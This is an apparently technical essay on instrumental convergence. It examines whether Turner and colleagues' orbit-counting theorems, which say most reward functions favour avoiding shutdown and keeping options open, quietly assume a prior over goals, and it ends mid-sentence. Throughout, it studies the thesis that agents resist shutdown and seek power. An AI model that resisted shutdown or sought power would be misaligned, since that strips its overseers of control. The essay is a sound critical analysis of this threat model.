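# Does counting permuted reward functions equally assume a prior over goals?

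## What it means to say that most goals favour keeping options open

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems both do better, in most circumstances, if they keep running, hold on to resources and avoid closing off choices early. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. In AI safety, it is a reason to worry about systems whose goals look harmless, since a system might resist shutdown simply because it cannot finish its task while switched off. Critics have answered that this view attributes human instincts to machines. For example, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed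 a survival instinct.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They wanted to show, without assuming any instincts, that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment. Their best-known conclusion is that in many environments most reward functions, which here stand for goals, make it optimal to keep a range of options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. How much we can learn from the theorem about a real AI system depends on what "most" means.

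### The formal setting

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Without rewards, a Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is the whole game screen.

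A reward function specifies the goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward over time. Later rewards are discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. Reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 1/2 the next step's reward counts for half. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient. In the limiting case, called average reward, only the long-run average per step counts, so reward the agent collects before settling into its long-run behaviour makes no difference.

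POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is Turner and colleagues' measure of how well placed an agent is to pursue goals in general. Take a state, find the best value the agent could get from there under one reward function, and average that best value over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

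Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of an optimal policy that starts from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, which it can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ denotes an average over reward functions, which requires a distribution over them. The other quantity in these theorems, the probability that an action is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function, also requires a distribution.

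### Candy now, or a choice later

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal guide to the early results, contains a small example. An agent begins at a state called Start. It can take candy at once, or it can wait. If it waits, it must then choose between chocolate and a hug. The agent stays forever in whichever of the three outcomes it picks.

Suppose the agent cares only about average reward. Then the rewards at Start and Wait don't matter, and the agent should head for the outcome with the highest reward. If the rewards are 3 for candy, 2 for chocolate and 1 for the hug, taking the candy is optimal. A permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all distinct reward functions that permuting it can produce. The three rewards here can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways.

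| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | take candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | take candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

Candy is best in two rows and waiting in four. The orbit count for waiting, meaning the share of the orbit's members that favour it when each member counts once, is therefore 2/3. (Strictly, a permutation may also move the rewards of Start and Wait. If both are 0, the orbit has 60 members instead of 6, and 40 of them favour waiting, so the share stays the same.)

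This figure comes from the number of final outcomes each choice allows, not from anything about chocolate or hugs. Waiting gives access to two outcomes and candy is only one. In a later post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner gets the two-to-one ratio by swapping candy's reward with that of either alternative. The claims about shutdown use the same reasoning. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, while the alternative leads to everything else the agent might end up doing. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings, so most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal, under average reward, not to die immediately. Most of those reward functions are nothing like the game's actual score.

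### From independent rewards to orbits

In the early post the 2/3 was a probability. Turner imagined drawing a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, independently and from the same distribution (IID, for "independent and identically distributed"). Candy then has a one in three chance of being the best of the three outcomes, so waiting is optimal for a patient agent with probability 2/3. POWER is also higher at Wait than at candy. With uniform draws, the expected maximum of n rewards is n/(n+1), so in the patient limit Wait, which can reach two outcomes, has a POWER of 2/3, while the candy state, which can reach only itself, has 1/2. An agent that looks just one step ahead doesn't favour waiting on average, because it compares the reward for candy with the reward for being at Wait, and each is equally likely to be higher.

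Turner explained that without the IID assumption, one could stipulate that only candy carries reward, and taking the candy would then be optimal with certainty. Turner used the assumption as a starting point and did not expect rewards in realistic tasks to be IID.

Even when state rewards are IID, the layout of the environment does not always determine which of two actions is more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues proved that the answer can change with the distribution of each state's reward. One of their counterexamples is a fork at which going up leads to a state with no further choices and going right leads to a state with one. Going right has more POWER for every continuous bounded distribution of state rewards. But if high rewards are more common than low ones, with the chance of a reward below x equal to x², and γ is 0.12, going up is optimal with probability about 0.91. Whether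 the action that leaves more options open is also more likely to be optimal can therefore depend on the distribution.

A result of the form "waiting is probably optimal" was thus only as good as the distribution behind it. The version that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), drops the IID requirement by changing the kind of statement. Turner and colleagues now begin with any distribution over reward functions, permute it in every possible way, and count how many of the permuted versions favour each option. Write $f_1(\mathcal{D})$ for, say, the probability that waiting is optimal under a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $f_2(\mathcal{D})$ for the probability that taking candy is. Then $f_1$ is at least $f_2$ "for most" distributions when, for every $\mathcal{D}$ in the class under study,

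$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{\mathcal{D}'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of members". This is a fairly weak sense of "most", since the favoured option only has to do better than the alternative in at least as many members of the orbit as it does worse. Counting ties in its favour then guarantees it at least half the orbit. The 2/3 in the candy example is more than the definition requires.

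The definition also covers individual goals, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single reward function. Its orbit is then a table like the one above. At the other extreme, an IID distribution is unchanged by any permutation, so its orbit has one member and the count reduces to an ordinary comparison of probabilities. The definition also handles the awkward case in which only candy carries reward. Permuting the three outcomes gives three versions, with the reward on candy, chocolate or the hug, and two of them favour waiting.

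### Does the count bring in a distribution after all?

Someone who defends the orbit results can point out that they hold for every reward function, so nobody had to state which goals are likely. However benign a reward function is, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. When a commenter on *The More Power At Stake* raised the assumption that all possibilities are equally probable, Turner replied that he was not trying to make claims about which variants people would actually specify. He was claiming that, in the situations the theorems cover, the vast majority of variants of every objective make power-seeking optimal. On this view, the theorem only counts permutations, and a prior over goals (a probability distribution over the goals an agent might have) is involved only if a reader adds one.

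The objection is that "majority" already involves a weighting. The figure of "two thirds" depends on counting each of the six reward functions equally. If the first row of the table has a weight of 9 and the others stay at 1, the share for waiting falls to 4/14, which is less than a third. No theorem about the environment rules out that weighting.

In a footnote to their definition, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that by speaking of "most" and comparing the orbit's members to voters, they "have endowed each orbit with the counting measure", which gives every member the same weight. They add that in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

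*Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* makes the related complaint that readers will take "for most distributions" to refer to the whole space of distributions, when the definition only compares distributions within a single orbit. Majorities within every orbit add up to an overall majority if the prior gives a goal and all its permutations the same probability, but they may not under other priors.

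So the defence is right that "for every reward function" needs no weights, but it goes too far if it also covers "most of its permutations", which does need them and is the phrase people tend to repeat.

### The count as a forecast

The wording matters because people often read the count as a forecast. Suppose waiting led to 99 outcomes instead of two. The orbit count for waiting would be 99/100, which is very natural to read as a 99 per cent chance that an agent will wait. Turner made the corresponding remark about the real world, where an agent has trillions of things to do if it stays alive and not much otherwise, so nearly all members of an orbit make survival optimal.

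Turner and colleagues themselves switch between the two readings, though they acknowledge it. In their discussion they write that agents which maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where the theorem's conditions hold. They then point out that there is prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and they caution that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) opens with the enormous risks that power-seeking systems would pose and, in the next sentence, summarises the earlier theorem as a fact about "most reward functions".

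Work that is careful about the quantifier can also slip from counting reward functions to assuming a distribution over them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) warns that the theorem concerns most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all of them. A few lines later, it describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in certain settings, the first being optimal policies "under symmetric reward distributions". This paraphrase adds a prior, because the 2021 theorem requires symmetry in the environment and does not assume a symmetric distribution over rewards.

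Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the same step on purpose. Tarsney reads a claim about "most final goals" as a claim about an agent with randomly generated goals, and requires any assignment of utilities to outcomes to be exactly as likely as each of its permutations. Tarsney justifies this requirement by our ignorance about what the agent wants. Because the assumption is explicit, readers can at least dispute it.

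In 2023 Turner added a note to both posts, in which he called them correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason was that they give an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, which would be a problem even if everyone agreed on how to weight an orbit.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how the count bears on behaviour. An agent maximises the values it has, not permutations of them. If its rewards are 3 for candy, 2 for chocolate and 1 for the hug, it takes the candy, and the other five rows of the table do not affect its choice. Thorstad's best guess at the intended link is that an agent that favours shutdown could easily have ended up with another member of the orbit if its design or training had gone slightly differently. On this reading, if many such agents are built, we should expect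 many of them to avoid shutdown. That may be true of some ways of building agents and false of others. The theorem cannot show which, because Turner and colleagues' model includes neither a training environment nor a process by which an agent learns its values.

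## Separate what holds for every goal from what holds for most

Claims that agents will keep their options open come in three strengths. In the strongest, the larger set of options contains everything in the smaller one, so choosing it is no worse under any goal. In the second, the sets only resemble each other, but each goal that favours the smaller set can be matched with a different goal that favours the larger. The third counts the goals in an orbit that favour each set and reports a majority. Only this orbit count needs weights on goals. Small changes to the candy example show how to tell the three claims apart.

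### When the larger set contains the smaller

Suppose that candy is still available after waiting, alongside chocolate and the hug. Under average reward, an agent that takes candy at once earns candy's reward in the long run, while an agent that waits can earn the highest of the three rewards. The highest of three numbers is never lower than any one of them, so waiting is optimal for all six goals in the table and for every other reward function on these states. In the original example, a weight of 9 on the first row pulled the share for waiting below a third, but here the share stays at 100% whatever the weights.

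But containment only makes waiting at least as good, not strictly better. In the two rows where candy is worth 3, the agent can have candy now or later and has no reason to prefer either, so predicting that it will wait requires a further assumption about how it breaks ties.

Tarsney proves a general version for agents that maximise expected utility in a finite decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. In Tarsney's simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) and some others. An agent that has randomly generated goals and breaks ties at random is then more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift a little more probability onto an outcome it prefers, so it chooses the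 larger set with probability 1.

Tarsney's definition of a randomly generated agent requires permuted utilities to be equally likely, but neither of these proofs uses that requirement. The proof for plain inclusion assumes only that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the proof for the stronger case assumes only that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. So a reader who rejects equal weights on permutations can still accept both results.

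Tarsney suggests that survival fits this pattern, with some idealisation, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing and a surviving agent can do nothing too. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The survival argument assumes that being destroyed and being idle lead to the same outcomes. In Turner and colleagues' model they don't, because shutdown is a separate state and a reward function can give it a high reward. Containment then depends on whether an agent that stays on can still shut down later. Under average reward, an agent that can shut down tomorrow loses nothing by staying on today. But if this is its only chance to shut down, staying on means giving up that option, just as waiting means giving up candy in the original example.

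Tarsney also quotes Gallow's objection, from *Instrumental Divergence*, that such results are uninteresting because gaining an ability without giving anything up is never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that the results can still approximately describe some real choices, but grants that real options are rarely, if ever, related in this way, since most actions rule something out. It isn't obvious that even a very successful bid for power would preserve every option the quieter alternative offers. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

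### What impatience and risk do to containment

Rewards the agent collects at Wait don't affect its average reward, so the average doesn't reflect what the agent loses by waiting. When later rewards count for less, waiting is no longer optimal for every goal.

Keep candy available after waiting, and set the rewards at Start and Wait to 0. If candy is worth c and the best outcome available after waiting is worth m, waiting is strictly better only when

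$$\gamma m > c$$

For an agent whose favourite is candy, m and c are the same number, so it should take the candy now at any γ below 1. If candy is worth 2 and something else is worth 3, waiting pays only when γ is above 2/3. If candy is worth 1, waiting pays when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 1/2, then, only two of the six goals favour waiting and the other four favour taking the candy. (If permutations may also move rewards onto Start and Wait, waiting leads by 37 goals to 19 with 4 ties, so the choice of states to permute matters too.)

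Risk has the same effect. If waiting has a chance p of leaving the agent with nothing, 1 − p replaces γ in the formula. An agent that likes candy best should accept no risk, while one that values candy at 1 should wait as long as p is below 2/3. Tarsney makes the general point that an agent will run some small risk to reach a set of lotteries that is larger in every direction, but may refuse any risk for a set that merely includes the one it already has.

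Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that keeps more outcomes reachable is less likely to be optimal. From one state, going north lets the agent reach every long-run outcome that going north-east does, and more. With independent uniform rewards, the northern position has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the north-eastern one. Yet as γ approaches 1, going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3. For most reward functions the northern route is a detour, and an agent that discounts future reward at all prefers the direct route.

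### Pairing goals when waiting gives something up

In the original example, candy is no longer available once the agent waits, so containment fails and some goals favour taking the candy. The goals can still be paired by a permutation that turns every goal favouring the smaller set into a different goal favouring the larger. Two swaps do this here. The table lists rewards in the order candy, chocolate, hug.

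| Goal that favours candy | After swapping candy and chocolate | After swapping candy and hug |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |

All four goals in the right-hand columns favour waiting. Making the same swap twice restores the original goal, so a swap can't turn two different goals into the same one. The pairing shows that for any goal that favours candy, another goal with the same three rewards favours waiting. None of this involves a probability, so it doesn't show which of the two goals an agent is likely to have.

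To generalise this, Turner and colleagues describe each option by how much time the agent spends in each state. One set of options "contains a copy" of a second if some swap of states turns the second into part of the first. The swap may exchange several pairs of states at once but must leave all other states unchanged. In the candy example, swapping candy and chocolate turns {candy} into {chocolate}, which is part of {chocolate, hug}.

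The main illustration uses two rooms with two states each. From the lower state of the left room, the agent can stay put or alternate between the two states. From the lower state of the right room, it can also move to the other state and stay there. Swapping corresponding states between the rooms turns the left room's two options into two of the right room's three.

For the result to hold at every discount rate, the copy has to match the whole path. In the candy example it doesn't, because the agent reaches candy in one step but has to pass through Wait to get to chocolate. If the agent had to spend one step at a state called Unwrap before reaching candy, swapping Unwrap with Wait and candy with chocolate would match the paths exactly. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. Under average reward, only the long-run outcomes have to match, which is why their results about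 shutdown use average reward.

Even under average reward, the result about single resting places is narrower than it may sound. For most reward functions, agents will not stay forever in any one particular state when others are available, but they might still pass through it, as a robot might idle for a while in the middle of a room. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave, so entering it means staying there.

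### From a pairing to "at least half"

For a claim to hold for "most" goals, Turner and colleagues require only that, in every orbit, the favoured option wins under at least as many reward functions as it loses under. Their proof relies on the larger set of options containing a copy of the smaller one. Let A be the smaller set, B the larger, and φ the swap that turns A into part of B. Let $V_R(A)$ be the value of the best option in A under a reward function R, and let φR be the reward function after the swap.

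1. Relabelling the states in both the options and the rewards changes no values, so $V_R(A)=V_{\phi R}(\phi A)$.
2. Since φA is part of B, the best option in B is at least as good as the best in φA. Therefore $V_{\phi R}(B)\geq V_R(A)$.
3. Step 2 holds for every reward function, so it also holds if we start from φR. Swapping twice restores R, which gives $V_R(B)\geq V_{\phi R}(A)$.
4. Now suppose that R favours the smaller set, so $V_R(A)>V_R(B)$. Putting the inequalities together,

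$$V_{\phi R}(A)\leq V_R(B)<V_R(A)\leq V_{\phi R}(B)$$

and φR favours the larger set.

5. The swap sends different reward functions to different reward functions, so the orbit has at least as many members that favour B as members that favour A.

With rewards of 3 for candy, 2 for chocolate and 1 for the hug, the chain in step 4 is 2 ≤ 2 < 3 ≤ 3. The same argument works for distributions over reward functions, with an average in place of a single value. If the agent has courses of action besides A and B, their outcomes must not include any that the swap exchanges. Otherwise the swap could also change how good those alternatives are.

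Step 2 applies containment again, to the copy instead of the original. Steps 1 to 4 establish the pairing, and only step 5 involves counting. The counting works because orbits are finite, since an environment with k states has at most k! permutations. Among all reward functions, infinitely many favour each side, and there are one-to-one maps in both directions, just as the whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers. A pairing alone therefore can't show that one side is larger. It can inside a finite orbit, where "at least half" means at least half of the members, with each counted once.

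The larger set may have an extra option, as the right-hand room does. Turner and colleagues show that if this option is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false, so at least one orbit has a strict majority for the larger set. Other orbits may have no such majority. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same number has an orbit of one member, which favours neither set.

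We also can't combine two such majorities into a ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that shutdown may have less POWER than the left room for most distributions, and the left room less than the right room for most distributions, but these may not be the same distributions. The overlap can be small. With the candy rewards, candy beats chocolate in half the orbit and chocolate beats the hug in half, but only one member in six has candy above chocolate above the hug.

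### How several copies raise the bound

One copy guarantees the result for only half of a reward function's permutations. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would give stronger results than an environment with one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that it would, under certain conditions. They also extended the argument to retargetable decision processes, whose outcomes can be redirected by permuting their parameters, even if those processes don't maximise reward.

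Suppose there are n permutations, each of which turns every goal favouring the smaller set into a permitted goal favouring the larger. Suppose also that no two of these permutations ever produce the same goal. If a members of the orbit favour the smaller set, the permutations produce n separate groups of a members each, all of which favour the larger set. At least na members therefore favour the larger set, and the orbit has at least (n + 1)a members in total. The smaller set can win in at most 1/(n + 1) of them, which leaves

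$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

in which the larger set does at least as well. The two swaps in the table above give n = 2 and hence 2/3. With 99 outcomes after waiting, the same reasoning gives 99/100.

Here n is the number of separate copies, which can differ from the number of extra options. In Tarsney's example with three outcomes, going up gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second should go up, and an agent with the opposite preference should go down, so each branch is better in exactly half of any orbit of three different utilities. The lower branch contains a copy of the upper one and an additional lottery, but that lottery only helps agents that would go down anyway. Counting it as a second copy would wrongly imply that going down is better two thirds of the time.

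### When two outcomes are equally good

Ties make it harder to say in words what the bound establishes. If two of the three outcomes in the original example are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the orbit has three members instead of six.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Comparison under average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | equally good |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | equally good |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | waiting is better |

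Waiting is optimal for all three goals, and taking candy is optimal for two of them. Waiting is strictly better for only one. So one could truthfully report that every goal in this orbit makes waiting optimal, or that two thirds make it optimal to take the candy. The definition of "most" compares strict preferences only, one against none, and waiting wins. The bound of 2/3 also holds, because it includes ties. But it would be wrong to say that two thirds of these goals favour waiting over candy. (Going through all six permutations would count each of the three members twice and leave the shares unchanged.)

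If the agent breaks each tie with a coin toss, it again waits in 2/3 of cases on average. But when γ is below 1 and the rewards at Start and Wait are held at 0, the agent strictly prefers to take the candy in the first two rows, since waiting would only delay a reward of 1. It then waits in only one of the three rows, even at γ = 0.999. A result about average reward therefore doesn't automatically apply to agents that are merely very patient. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, but they leave the corresponding question about the probability of being optimal to future work.

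### The distribution one started with may be in the minority

Given any distribution over goals, the orbit theorems make a claim about most of the family consisting of that distribution and all its permutations. They are often summarised as holding "for every distribution over goals", which can wrongly suggest that the claim must hold for whatever a reader happens to believe about an agent.

For example, suppose a developer has good reason to think that an agent will value exactly one of the three outcomes, with a 90 per cent chance of candy, 5 per cent of chocolate and 5 per cent of the hug. Under average reward, waiting is then optimal with probability 10 per cent. Permuting the distribution moves the 90 per cent to chocolate or to the hug, and in either case waiting is optimal with probability 95 per cent. Two of the three distributions therefore favour waiting, as the theorem requires.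 The developer's own distribution is the exception, and the theorem gives the developer no reason to abandon it.

Turner used the computer game Minesweeper to explain the step from the early theorems to the orbit theorems. Players click on tiles in a grid and lose if they click on one that hides a mine. Turner compared the early results, for IID rewards, to learning that at least half the tiles hide mines. A player might reply that the mines could all be on the right, and that nobody has to click at random. Turner compared the orbit results to learning that, for every tile, there is a mine under that tile, its mirror image across the diagonal, or both.

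This rules out some layouts of the board, including the one with all the mines on the right. It also limits how safe any method of choosing tiles and its mirror image can both be. Let p be the chance that a player's method hits a mine, and p′ the chance that the mirrored method does. For every tile, either it or its mirror image has a mine, so p + p′ is at least 1, and at least one of the two chances is 1/2 or more. This result still holds when the mines fill the diagonal and everything below it, but a player who only clicks above the diagonal never hits one, so p is 0 and p′ is 1.

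So to find out whether a particular player is in danger, we need to know how that player chooses tiles. The same is true of agents and how they get their goals. Clark describes these results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent".

### Which options can be ranked without knowing the goals

Tarsney asks how far options can be ranked by power when the agent's final goals are unknown. Containment allows some comparisons. Relabelled copies allow more, but here Tarsney's proofs begin to assume that permuted utilities are equally likely. If one set of lotteries includes a copy of another, a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second. The example with the upper and lower branches shows that it need not be more likely. If the copy lies strictly inside the larger set, with room in every direction, the agent is more likely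 to choose the larger set, though not certain to.

Many pairs of options fit none of these descriptions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can fill the gap. With three outcomes, the proof comes down to whether a veto or a boost gives more power. An agent with the veto can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. An agent with the boost can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

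| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable prefers the veto, because it protects against the bad outcome. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers the boost. Permuting the utilities changes neither preference, so every member of the first row's orbit prefers the veto and every member of the second row's orbit prefers the boost. To say which option a randomly generated agent would probably choose, one has to know how likely each kind of agent is, and treating permutations equally does not determine that. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power defined without reference to how a class of agents gets its goals will either leave some options unranked or fail to predict what the agents choose.

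Tarsney expects the ranking to predict more for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power makes every possible lottery available, so no other position is better for any goal. Every agent with a preference between outcomes would give up the boost for it. An agent with utilities 1, 0, 0 would also give up the veto, but one with utilities 1, 1, 0 would gain nothing by doing so, because it can already use the veto to rule out its only bad outcome. Because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

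This still compares having absolute power with not having it, and an agent usually has to take a risk to gain that power. Suppose an agent is certain to get candy unless it bids for power. With probability q the bid succeeds and the agent picks its favourite outcome. Otherwise it gets its least favourite. If the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the expected reward from bidding is 1 + 2q. An agent that values candy at 3 should bid only if success is certain, one that values it at 2 should bid if q is above 1/2, and one that values it at 1 should bid at any chance of success. Bidding is therefore better for four of the six goals at q = 0.9, but for only two at q = 0.4.

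Tarsney makes the same qualification, that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to risk or give up a great deal to seek it. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn a good deal from instrumental convergence about future AI systems if they have superhuman abilities and a real chance of controlling almost everything, but relatively little if they live among many other powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives.

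## Work out which prior the equal count amounts to

Counting every member of an orbit equally amounts to a uniform distribution within that orbit, as critics of the orbit theorems say. But the count gives no weights to the orbits themselves, so it can't amount to a single prior over goals. It matches the whole family of exchangeable priors, which give a goal and all its permutations the same probability. An option wins at least a share p of every orbit if and only if every exchangeable prior gives that option a probability of winning of at least p.

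The proof takes a few lines. It is original but uses a standard fact about exchangeability that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

### The proof in both directions

Suppose an environment has k states, and let W be the set of reward functions that make a given option, such as waiting, optimal.

Suppose first that every exchangeable prior gives W a probability of at least p. For any orbit, the distribution that spreads probability equally over its members is exchangeable, because a permutation only shuffles those members among themselves. The probability of W under this distribution is the share of the orbit that lies in W, so that share is at least p.

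Now suppose instead that at least a share p of every orbit lies in W, and let μ be any exchangeable prior. Draw a reward function R from μ and shuffle its rewards with a permutation φ, chosen at random from all k! of them. The shuffling makes no difference to the distribution, because μ is exchangeable, so the shuffled function lies in W with probability μ(W). We can also work out this probability one reward function at a time:

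$$\mu(W)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mu}\left[\frac{|\{\phi:\phi R\in W\}|}{k!}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mu}\left[\text{share of }R\text{'s orbit in }W\right]\geq p$$

The last step holds because an average of numbers that are all at least p is at least p. The argument also covers continuous priors, under which any single reward function has probability zero. For these priors, "exchangeable" means that permuting the states leaves the whole distribution unchanged.

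The middle step replaces a count of permutations with a count of distinct members of the orbit. When some states have equal rewards, several permutations produce the same reward function, but each member comes from the same number of permutations. If ψ turns R into R′, then any permutation that does the same consists of one that leaves R unchanged, followed by ψ. So the number of permutations that produce each member equals the number that leave R unchanged, and the repetitions cancel.

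A larger example is the agent Thorstad describes in Turner and colleagues' two-room environment, which has eight states. The agent values shutdown at 3, two other states at 2, two at 1 and the remaining three at 0. Eight states have 40,320 permutations, and each member of the orbit arises from 3! × 2! × 2! = 24 of them, so the orbit has 1,680 members. Under average reward, 321 of these members, or about 19 per cent, strictly favour shutdown. The share is the same if we count permutations instead. Someone who calls this agent lucky to favour shutdown is treating the 19 per cent as a probability, which an exchangeable prior concentrated on this orbit would justify. Thorstad doubts that the agent could easily have had the permuted values.

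The same argument, applied to the difference between two shares, covers the definition of "most" for individual goals. Every orbit has at least as many members that strictly favour waiting as members that strictly favour candy if and only if every exchangeable prior makes a strict preference for waiting at least as probable as one for candy. Both sides of the equivalence must use the same event, because ties can make the share of goals for which an option is optimal differ from the share for which it is strictly better.

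### Dealing rewards from an urn

De Finetti studied exchangeability for sequences of observations whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. We can treat a reward function as a sequence of observations by listing the rewards of its states in some order. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, describe the finite case with urns. An urn holds k balls, each marked with one of the k rewards, and each state gets one ball, drawn without replacement. Every arrangement of those rewards is then equally likely, so each urn corresponds to one orbit. They prove that when the observations have finitely many possible values, every exchangeable distribution is a mixture of such urns with uniquely determined weights.

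An exchangeable prior over goals can thus give each orbit any weight, but it must divide that weight equally among the orbit's members. The orbit count fixes only this equal division.

Independent rewards are a special case. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (2021) gives an example with three draws, with replacement, from an urn of two red balls and one green. In the candy example, the equivalent prior gives each outcome, independently, a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. This prior breaks down into four orbits.

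| Rewards in the orbit | Weight of the orbit | Share for which waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 8/27 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 12/27 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 6/27 | 2/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/27 | 1 |

Multiplying each weight by its share and adding the results gives 25/27. Different weights would give a different total, but never less than 2/3, the lowest number in the last column.

We can also read that minimum as the price of a bet. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, study people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. They describe such beliefs by the highest price a person would pay for each bet, which is the bet's lowest expected value across a set of priors. If a ticket pays 1 when waiting is optimal, someone who is sure only that the prior is exchangeable should be willing to pay up to 2/3 for it.

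### Three priors that agree about waiting

If the equivalence holds, very different exchangeable priors will all give waiting a probability of at least 2/3 in the original candy example, where candy is no longer available after waiting. We can check this under average reward, using priors over the rewards of the three outcomes.

Independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1, give the 2/3 that Turner first obtained.

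Now let the rewards be independent but heavy-tailed, so that a reward exceeds x with probability 1/√x for every x above 1. Half the time, the best of the three outcomes is worth more than four times as much as the second best. Waiting is still just as likely to be optimal, because each outcome still has a one in three chance of being the best. POWER, however, no longer makes sense, since the expected rewards are infinite. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for distributions with a bounded range, but their results about which action is probably optimal allow any distribution.

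For the third prior, choose one of the three outcomes at random and give it a reward of 1, with 0 for the others. All the probability now sits on a single orbit of three members. Two of these put the reward on chocolate or the hug, so waiting again has a probability of 2/3. (If the rewarded state could also be Start or Wait, the orbit would have five members. Two would favour waiting and one would favour candy, while the other two would make no difference to the long-run average.)

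Rewards are not independent under the third prior, because learning that candy has the reward rules it out for the other two outcomes. The prior is also not a mixture of independent priors, in which one first draws a distribution and then draws every reward independently from it. Kerns and Székely give the example of two balls, marked 0 and 1, drawn without replacement. If the draws were a mixture of independent ones, the chance of drawing a 1 would have to be zero, because two 1s are impossible, and also one, because two 0s are impossible. The same conflict arises with three outcomes, since a mixture that never rewards two of them at once can't reward any, but the third prior always rewards one.

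Exchangeable priors are therefore a wider class than the IID priors of Turner's early results, even if we include mixtures of IID priors. The difference hardly matters for questions about a few states in a large environment. Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that if rewards can take c values and we look at m of n exchangeable states, their joint distribution lies within 2cm/n of a mixture of independent ones, where the greatest possible distance is 2. With one rewarded state among 1,000, the rewards of any three states are within 0.012 of such a mixture. But whether an action is optimal can depend on every outcome the agent could reach, and when m equals n the bound rules out nothing.

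### What the weights between orbits can change

All three priors gave exactly 2/3 because every orbit they covered has the same share. When shares differ between orbits, exchangeable priors can give very different results.

Tarsney's choice between vetoing one of three outcomes and boosting one of them is a case of this kind. If the utilities in descending order are a, b and c, the veto is better when

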